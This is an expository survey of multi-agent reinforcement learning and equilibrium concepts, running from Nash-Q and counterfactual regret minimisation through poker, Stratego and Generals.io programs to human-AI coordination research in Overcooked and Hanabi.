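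## Nash-Q learning and the dispute over equilibrium as a goal

A programmer who knows the rules of an agent's world can use Bellman's equation to work out the agent's best policy. Most learning agents have to start without those rules. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published in 1992, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

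Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × V(s′) ]

V(s′) = the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The new experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so if α is 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.5. The estimates converge on the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

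### Replacing the maximum

This method runs into difficulty when a second agent is also learning. The reward for an action now depends on what the other agent does, and the other agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the value to be estimated keeps changing. The agent can keep a separate estimate for each pair of actions, Q(s, a, b), where b is the other agent's action. But it can no longer set V to the highest entry, because it doesn't choose b. In matching pennies, Anna's highest entry is 1, which she would get every time only if Ben always chose the action that made him lose.

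Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with the case of two agents with exactly opposed goals. His algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum with the minimax value:

V(s) = the highest, over all mixed policies p, of [ the lowest, over all b, of Σ p(a) × Q(s, a, b) ]

For matching pennies this gives 0, the correct value. Minimax-Q provably converges to the correct values in every zero-sum game. Its policies can also randomise, which helps against an opponent that exploits predictable choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that minimax-Q won 37.5% of its games against an adversarial challenger, while an ordinary Q-learner won none because its fixed choices were fully predictable.

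Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the idea to games in which interests only partly conflict. The Q-values of all the agents in a state form a table of payoffs, known as a stage game, and Nash-Q uses an equilibrium of that table:

Vᵢ(s) = agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game (Q₁(s), …, Qₙ(s))

Each agent therefore has to estimate the other agents' Q-values as well as its own. It also has to pick the same equilibrium as the others, or their learned values will assume different future play. If the stage game is the stag hunt, one agent might record a value of 4 for the state, expecting both to hunt stag, while the other records 3, expecting both to hunt hare.

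Nash-Q provably converges if every stage game that arises during learning meets one of two conditions, and the agents always update at the matching equilibrium:

- **Global optimum:** one joint action gives every agent its highest payoff. The stag hunt qualifies, since both hunters do best at "stag, stag".
- **Saddle point:** there is an equilibrium at which no agent loses if another one deviates. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because a defector gains if the other player switches to cooperating.

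Nash-Q's convergence proof requires that every stage game during learning have a global optimum, where each agent gets its highest possible payoff, or that every one have a saddle point, an equilibrium where no agent loses if the others deviate. Many ordinary games have neither. Suppose two drones must use the same radio channel. On channel A the first drone gets 2 and the second gets 1, on channel B these payoffs are reversed, and both get nothing if they choose different channels. Each drone prefers a different equilibrium, so there is no global optimum, and each can lose if the other departs from an equilibrium, so there is no saddle point.

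Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample to a step in Hu and Wellman's original 1998 proof and proposed stronger assumptions. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, objected that the convergence conditions cover little beyond zero-sum and common-payoff games. The conditions must also hold for all the intermediate Q-values during learning, which a designer can hardly check in advance.

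Nash-Q can converge even when the conditions of its convergence theorem don't hold. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games whose stage games violated those conditions. It always converged in the first, which has a unique set of equilibrium values, and sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three such sets. In both games, Nash-Q agents found a jointly optimal path more often than ordinary Q-learners did.

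### The 2007 debate

Shoham and his co-authors thought that the awkward theorems came from a deeper confusion. A minimax policy is useful advice because it guarantees a payoff, but a Nash equilibrium tells a player nothing about what to do until the others are playing their parts. If the agents need some outside device to choose the same equilibrium, it is unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all. An equilibrium of the stage game may also be a poor guide to a long encounter, as Shoham and colleagues showed with this game:

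| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. But if she always plays Down, the column player learns to play Left and she gets 2 a round. If she always plays Up, he learns to play Right and she gets 3, so she does better by teaching him than by making the best choice in each round.

They concluded that researchers were pursuing five separate agendas and should say which one they meant:

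| Agenda | Question |
|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule find an equilibrium or another property of a game? |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn among other learners? |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents with a common designer learn to control a system together? |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should an agent learn in order to earn a high reward? |

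For the last agenda, two of them had proposed a test that doesn't use equilibrium. A learner should do almost as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, get nearly its minimax payoff against anyone else, and perform well against copies of itself.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with a set of replies. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) thought the critique was still too attached to game theory. A player in simulated robot soccer shares the field with 21 others and makes about ten decisions a second with incomplete information. In principle this is a game with equilibria, but Stone saw little hope of finding one and thought that modeling the problem as a game did little to solve it. His own agents learned narrower skills, such as how and where to pass. He saw even auctions, a celebrated success of game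 theory, as partly a failure, because designers had simplified them in ways that bidders could exploit.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agreed that there had been "a rush to equilibrium" but defended the concept as a tool for prediction. For economists, the main question is when play will come to resemble an equilibrium. They rejected the normative agenda because it assumes that the learning rules start in equilibrium, which is what a theory of learning should explain. They also disputed the rock-paper-scissors example, arguing that a tournament's winner need not play an equilibrium strategy and that the better test is whether some strategy would beat the whole population of entrants on average.

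They added that teaching helps a player only when the same players keep meeting. In a large population with random pairings, a player has almost no influence on her future opponents and can concentrate on the current round. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes an experiment that supports this. People played a prisoner's dilemma 300 times. In the last 50 rounds, they cooperated 65% of the time with a fixed partner, compared with 15% when the experimenter reshuffled groups of four after every round.

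Erev and Roth argued that models without foresight, which ignore how a choice affects opponents' later behaviour, often predict people well. One such model updates its score for an action by giving 45% weight to the latest payoff and 55% to the old score, then chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. In a test on ten randomly selected constant-sum games, its forecasts were more accurate than the average behaviour of 16 other pairs of people playing the same game. Its parameters came from a separate study of individual decisions, so its success wasn't due to fitting the same data. The equilibrium forecast was more accurate than the behaviour of one other pair but less accurate than the average of two. This is a poor result for equilibrium as a description of people, because constant-sum games are strategically the same as zero-sum games, where the case for equilibrium is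 strongest.

In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) doubted that the agendas could stay separate. An engineer building a system of independent agents needs to compute what will happen, describe how real agents behave and decide how her own should act. Their example was parents who share the school run. Each parent wants only to get her own children to school quickly, yet together they produce what looks like a well-controlled transport system. Equilibrium analysis is useful there because nobody has programmed the parents to cooperate.

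### Why play might reach an equilibrium

Reasoning is one route to equilibrium, but in most games it requires more than common knowledge that everyone is rational, as the first section explained. The two drones could be perfectly rational, and each could know this about the other, yet neither could deduce which channel to use. Fudenberg and Levine point out that Nash realised players need some way to coordinate their expectations.

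The other approach is gradual learning. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has thrown rock twice, paper twice and scissors once, the best response is paper. The long-run frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games and some other classes of games, but not in general. Each player assumes the opponent's habits are fixed, which is wrong when the opponent is also learning.

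More sophisticated learners start with probabilities for the opponent's possible strategies in the whole repeated game and update them with each move. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learners end up in an equilibrium of the repeated game if their starting beliefs don't rule out what the others will actually do. This is a strong assumption when there are so many possible strategies.

Tuyls and Parsons prefer an evolutionary account that requires much less of the players. In the replicator dynamic, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average. If a population settles at a point and returns to it after small disturbances, that point is a Nash equilibrium. But the population may not settle. In matching pennies, it circles the equilibrium without reaching it.

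Theorists have since improved the guarantees. The 2026 paper *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* shows that independent agents can reach equilibrium using only payoff feedback. The result covers the same two classes of games where the early algorithms worked, pure conflict and identical interests.

### Hardness and regret

Computer scientists have proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even in a one-round game between two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a reliably fast method. The time every known method needs to find an equilibrium can grow extremely fast as the number of actions increases, although two-player zero-sum games are an exception. If a natural learning method quickly reached equilibrium in every game, a programmer could simulate it to solve the hard problem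 quickly. We should therefore expect learning to converge slowly, or not at all, in at least some games.

Learners can reliably achieve a weaker goal, low regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned by always playing it against the moves her opponents actually made. Suppose that after ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors she has broken even, and her opponent has thrown rock five times, paper once and scissors four times. Always playing rock would have earned her 3, paper 1 and scissors −4. Under regret matching, she ignores the negative figure and next plays rock with probability 3/4 and paper with probability 1/4. Over time her average regret falls to zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the basis of many poker programs, extends this idea to games with hidden cards.

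When everyone learns in this way, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. A traffic light illustrates the stricter idea of a correlated equilibrium. It gives each driver a recommendation, and a driver who has seen hers does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player only has to prefer following the recommendations to committing in advance to one fixed action. More demanding versions of regret matching reach correlated equilibria.

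These are easier targets, but *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) lists several drawbacks. A game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, which makes the problem of equilibrium selection worse. Some include actions that are inferior whatever the other players do, because following the recommendations as a whole can still beat any fixed action. Players also need a way to coordinate. In Markov games, these equilibria can also be hard to compute if their recommendations depend only on the current state. Low regret is a questionable goal too. Shoham and colleagues note that it requires constant defection in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed and so leaves out any cooperation a player might have encouraged.

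### Risk-averse quantal response equilibria

Mazumdar and colleagues changed the players instead. Theirs choose noisily, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and they are also averse to risk. Each imagines that an adversary can shift the other players' behaviour from their actual policy q to a worse one, p, at a cost. She chooses her policy π to maximise

the lowest, over all p, of [ expected payoff against p + D(p, q)/τ ] − ε × ν(π)

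D measures how far p is from q. A larger τ lowers the penalty for moving p away from q, which makes the player more cautious. The last term penalises predictable policies, so a larger ε makes choices more random. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of policies in which each player maximises this score given the others' policies.

The stag hunt shows the effect of caution. If the other hunter goes for the stag 90% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.6 on average. With τ = 1 and a standard choice of D, the imagined adversary cuts the 90% to about 14%, and hunting stag scores 2.15 once the adversary's penalty is included. Hunting hare scores 3 for certain, so before any noise the cautious hunter prefers hare.

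To show that an RQE can be computed, Mazumdar and colleagues turned each imagined adversary into an extra player. They then proved that, in the enlarged game, averaging each original player's policy over any coarse correlated equilibrium gives an RQE. Low-regret learners can therefore find one. For two players and some standard choices of D and ν, the condition is

ε₁ × ε₂ ≥ 1 / (τ₁ × τ₂)

The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the guarantee covers every game. But players who make few mistakes must be very cautious to meet the condition. Neither mistakes nor caution alone is known to give such a guarantee.

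The result also extends to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. In *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) replaced the Nash value in Nash-Q with the RQE value and proved that the updates converge in games without a fixed end. The proof requires further conditions, including ones that make the RQE unique. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) extends the approach to actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and its value together.

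Mazumdar and colleagues also compared RQE with human play in 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, all variants of matching pennies. In each game, some setting of the parameters within the tractable range reproduced people's average choices to within 1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because average play in a game with two actions each amounts to two numbers, and the researchers could adjust two values of τ and two of ε separately for every game. The fit shows that the tractable range is compatible with average human play in these games, but it doesn't show that RQE would predict play in a new game, as Erev and Roth's model did with its parameters fixed beforehand.

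For designers, stability may be a better reason to use RQE. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose the first option, x each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium switches options as x passes 1, so when x is near 1, a 1% error in a learned value can change which option the agents choose. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) proved that RQE policies change only in proportion to such errors, given suitable noise and caution.

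They also measured how much reward agents give up by being cautious. In a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, pairs of less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and scored nearly 60 together, while the most cautious pairs hunted hare and scored about 20. The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time. The cautious agents kept most of their score, but the stag hunters, including those trained with a version of Nash-Q, lost a large share of theirs. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their score when the partner did this 30% of the time, compared with less than 40% for Nash-based agents. These percentages are relative to each pair's score with a reliable partner, so a pair of hare hunters that keeps all of its 20 still scores less than a pair of stag hunters that loses half of its 60.

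## Poker and Stratego, where equilibrium play wins

Equilibrium has worked best as a design goal in games between two players with opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that the programs that first outplayed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker were all designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium rather than to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

A player who follows an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game can't lose on average if the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors she can't win on average either, but in poker she profits from her opponent's mistakes. An opponent who folds the best possible hand, for example, loses money to her even if she has never studied how he plays.

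The players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to use. Suppose Anna takes her policy from one equilibrium and Ben takes his from another. Her policy guarantees her at least the value of the game, and his holds her to at most that value. She therefore gets exactly that value, and neither player can gain by changing policy, so their two policies together are also an equilibrium. The two drones in the previous section did need to agree, because they both get nothing if one uses channel A and the other uses channel B.

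### Exploitability

Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium, so researchers need to know how far off they are. The usual measure is exploitability, the average amount that a perfect opponent would win. As Samuel Sokota explains in MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, this opponent at poker can't see a player's cards but knows what she would do with any hand. If J is the first seat's expected payoff and π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two seats, then

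exploitability = ½ × [ the highest J against π₂ − the lowest J against π₁ ]

A program that throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses 0.25 a round on average to an opponent who always throws paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and the equilibrium has 0.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

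For years the leading poker programs found their policies by regret matching, the learning rule from the previous section under which a player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trace the method to the economists Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000. The table below follows a learner through three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The figures are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

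| Round | Her probabilities | She throws | Opponent throws | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | paper | scissors | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | rock | scissors | 3, 0, 0 |

In round 1, paper would have earned 1 instead of −1, so its regret rises by 2. Rock would have drawn, so its regret rises by 1. By round 4, only rock has any regret left, so she will throw it every time.

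Her latest policy is now as exploitable as a policy can be. Her average policy over the four rounds is about 54% rock, 33% paper and 13% scissors, which is better but still loses 0.42 a round to a perfect opponent. The average keeps improving with more rounds. Suppose both players use regret matching until neither has an average regret above a small number ε. Anna's best fixed throw against Ben's average play then earns at most ε more than she actually earned, and the same is true of Ben's best fixed throw against Anna's average play. Their actual earnings add up to zero, so the two best replies together earn at most 2ε, and the exploitability of the average policies is at most ε.

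A hand of poker involves a series of decisions, and there are far too many complete plans to keep a regret for each. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can keep separate regrets at each decision point and still minimise its regret for the whole game. Their method is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A common version repeats these steps:

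1. The program deals a hand and plays every seat with the current policies, which are random at first.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows how every seat would have responded.
3. For each alternative, it adds the difference from the current policy's value to that action's total regret.
4. It uses regret matching to turn the totals into new probabilities.

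For example, a player facing a bet might call half the time and fold otherwise. If calling is worth −0.4 on average and folding is worth −1, her policy is worth −0.7, so the regret for calling rises by 0.3 and the regret for folding falls by 0.3. CFR then multiplies these changes by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this decision if the player herself always steered towards it. If that probability is 0.1, the regret for calling rises by 0.03 and the regret for folding falls by 0.03.

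In two-player zero-sum games, CFR's average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium. In other finite games, CFR guarantees only that a player does as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight, and that she stops using dominated actions, which are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do. These include actions that become dominated once other dominated actions are removed. Many outcomes that are not Nash equilibria meet both conditions.

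### Pluribus and the Lemonade Stand

Six-player poker therefore tested whether the approach could work without its guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus passed the test in 2019, but only after they had stopped aiming for equilibrium.

In games such as Lemonade Stand, a player can lose while following an exact equilibrium strategy (Facebook AI, 2019). Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, and so do 2, 6 and 10. Suppose Anna and Chloe work out the first and go to 12 and 8, while Ben works out the second and goes to 2. Ben is too close to Anna and would do better at 4. The three chosen spots are not an equilibrium, even though each belongs to one.

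Brown and Sandholm found no other solution concept that convincingly avoids the problem. They decided to aim simply for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

Pluribus still used the tools of equilibrium play. It first spent eight days computing a rough strategy for the whole game by CFR, playing copies of itself and treating similar hands and bets as identical. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 of cloud computing. During a match it refined this strategy by looking ahead, which is harder in poker than in chess. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a program secretly chooses first and assumes that its opponent will then play the equilibrium, all three choices score zero. It might then settle on rock every time, which the opponent could beat by switching to paper. Pluribus guarded against this problem by letting every player in its lookahead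 choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the original and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before looking at the one it had, so that its bets revealed less about its cards.

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study Pluribus's habits, but Pluribus didn't adapt to them. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. The researchers adjusted the winnings to reduce the effect of luck, for instance by subtracting an estimated value for a strong deal.

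Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is a compulsory bet, here 100 chips, so this is about five chips a hand. Professionals consider that a very high win rate, but the statistical margin was narrow. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, and a two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 32 thousandths a hand on average, with a standard error of 15. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker, later did the same and lost only 5 thousandths a hand, with a standard error of 10, which is compatible with breaking even.

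### How regularisation steadies self-play

CFR becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities for what a player is hiding. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

The obvious alternative is to train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning against copies of itself. But a network that learns to beat its latest copy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. CFR gets round such cycles by averaging its policies, which is awkward when each policy is a large network. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method whose latest policy converges without averaging. They call it magnetic mirror descent:

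next policy = the π that maximises [ expected payoff of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy) ]

KL measures how far one policy is from another. The term with α is the regularisation, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, the "magnet". The magnet is usually uniformly random play, but it can also be a model of human play, as in some programs for the board game Diplomacy. The last term limits the size of each update, and a larger η allows larger updates.

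Matching pennies shows why α and η have to be chosen together. When both players choose heads with probability close to 1/2, each joint update multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by about √(1 + η²) / (1 + αη).

| Pull α | Step size η | Distance after each update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | × 1.005 | spirals away |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | × 0.995 | spirals in |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | × 1.065 | spirals away |

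Without a pull towards random play, each player overshoots in response to the other. A small pull stops this, but only if the updates are also small.

Sokota and D'Orazio's team proved that, with a random magnet and small enough updates, play in one-round zero-sum games converges exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium with β = 1/α. This equilibrium usually differs from the Nash equilibrium because the magnet makes play too random, though the two are the same in matching pennies. A designer can bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium by lowering α during training, but then has to lower η too.

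### A test of the simpler methods

Standard policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, already contain similar terms. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that researchers had dismissed these methods because of poor tuning, often with too little randomness. They wrote software to compute exact exploitability in five games with hundreds of millions to nearly 30 billion states, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs.

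The three standard policy gradient methods, one of which was magnetic mirror descent, did best and performed about equally well. Most of the methods based on CFR or on repeatedly computing best responses did much worse. Because Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result and did the tuning themselves, they published every run. They warn that four of the games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that all the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

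Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite recent proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of states. Their own policy gradient program won on average against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit hold'em, without looking ahead during play.

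### Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained the Stratego program Ataraxos through regularised self-play, using one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. They began with strong regularisation and large updates and reduced both over 163 million games. Weakening the regularisation too quickly brought fast early gains, but play then became predictable, often easy to exploit, and slow to improve.

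A third network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos sampled possible arrangements from this network, played each candidate move forward against a copy of itself, and updated its policy once more, with a penalty for straying from the trained policy. This lookahead raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty, lookahead lowered the rating to 1733, because the program was learning to exploit the quirks of its own copy.

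Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player. Niemeijer was paid extra for wins and draws, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could repeatedly exploit any weakness he found. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and Vinitsky's team estimate that DeepNash, an earlier DeepMind program that also used regularised self-play, cost $3 million to $4.5 million. DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 championship.

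*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses an even simpler method for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent trained only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier systems for such games had often needed human examples, extra rewards or a pool of past opponents. A bonus for random play served as the regularisation, alongside a standard limit on each update. Early training games placed the two bases close together so that a beginner could win by chance.

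After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent finished first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. For these games, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters, which was stronger than the latest version. They suspect that the average retains effective responses to opponents that the latest version no longer encounters. This resembles the averaging in CFR, but averaging network parameters is not the same as averaging policies and has no comparable guarantee.

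Specialised game-solving methods still have successes. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used advances in search for hidden-information games to build Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

### What the wins are evidence for

The Stratego and Generals.io results are evidence that people do not play equilibrium strategies. Equilibrium players would not have lost on average, so even the best humans must have been playing other strategies.

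These results support equilibrium as a training target. A fixed policy close to equilibrium should hold up against someone who has weeks to study it, as Ataraxos did. However, a human champion isn't a perfect opponent, and Stratego is far too large to compute the program's exploitability. Brown and Sandholm mention programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II that beat top players but began to lose as people gained experience against them. They suggest this may have happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The best evidence that self-play produces hard-to-exploit policies therefore comes from the much smaller games studied by Rudolph and colleagues, who could measure exploitability.

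Pluribus is better evidence for self-play than for equilibrium, since CFR was not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with six players, and an equilibrium would not have guaranteed a win. But six-player poker may suit self-play unusually well. Facebook AI acknowledges that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that self-play fails in some very simple coordination games.

Theory also explains why training against copies of itself prepares a program to play strangers in two-player zero-sum games. Any equilibrium the copies reach is safe against every opponent. A program that has to cooperate lacks this guarantee, because its partner may have learned a different equilibrium. The techniques behind Ataraxos also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but the players in those games had all been trained together.

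## Overcooked and Hanabi, where agents must work with strangers

An agent loses nothing by wrongly assuming that its opponent will play perfectly, but it can lose a great deal by wrongly assuming this of a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI chooses left or right, and then a person also chooses left or right.

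The first game is zero-sum. The AI goes right, because the person's best reply there leaves the AI with 3, which is more than it expects from going left. If the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the second game, the AI and the person receive the same payoff. The AI goes left, because the person's best reply there gives them 8 each. If the person makes a mistake, they get 1 each, the worst result in the game.

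Shared payoffs also change what agents experience during self-play. In a zero-sum game, each copy of the agent earns reward by finding the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new situations. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out that this stops when the copies cooperate. Once they find one good way to work together, neither gains by trying another, so they may never meet a partner who does things differently.

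### The 2019 Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Five kitchens posed different problems:

- **Cramped Room:** the cooks easily bump into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages:** one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver.
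- **Coordination Ring:** the cooks have to move round a loop without blocking each other.
- **Forced Coordination:** neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit:** passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They then trained one neural network on each set to copy what people did. The first network served as a training partner for some of the agents. The second was a "proxy human" for testing, which those agents had not played with during training.

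Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. Agents trained in a population of other agents had the same trouble, but agents trained with the first human model did far better. An agent trained directly with the proxy also scored far higher than the self-play agents, so the proxy's mistakes explain only part of their drop in score.

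The self-play agents had become too specialised. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for soup from that pot while its partner filled the bottom one.

Sixty people recruited online then played with the agents. The agent that had trained with a human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by stepping aside for one that kept to a particular route. The proxy couldn't learn during a game, so tests with it probably exaggerated how badly self-play agents do with people.

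### Cross-play and the meaning of a hint

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use cross-play instead. They train agents with the same method several times from different random starting points, then pair agents from different runs. A big drop from the self-play score means the agents learned incompatible habits in different runs.

The drop in score can be large when a task has many equally good solutions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 in cross-play.

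The card game Hanabi makes the problem worse, because players have to communicate through their moves. Each player can see her partner's cards but not her own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, and score a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token to point out all her partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

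Suppose Anna tells Ben that one of his cards is green. If they have agreed to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, Ben also learns that he should play it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the card's colour grounded information and the agreement a convention.

Self-play agents invent conventions that strangers can't guess. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. These self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their usual partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs.

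### Other-Play

In a simple coordination game, two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both get its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because it is worth more. But a stranger who also wants one of the nine can't know which one to pull, so the two match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Both would do better to pull the one lever with a different value and get 0.9.

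Other-Play finds that solution by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. If J is the expected score and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the method looks for

the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average, over all φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

An agent that favours the third lever now meets partners that favour the fifth or the eighth, while the 0.9 lever is the same for everyone. Other-Play therefore leads the players to a choice that they can reach separately, though it earns slightly less than they could get by agreeing in advance.

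In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. A good cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people, because agents from separate runs can share a habit that people don't have.

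Other-Play works only if the designer can list the game's symmetries. It also does not eliminate some conventions. For example, agents can still use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", because that code works however the colours are shuffled.

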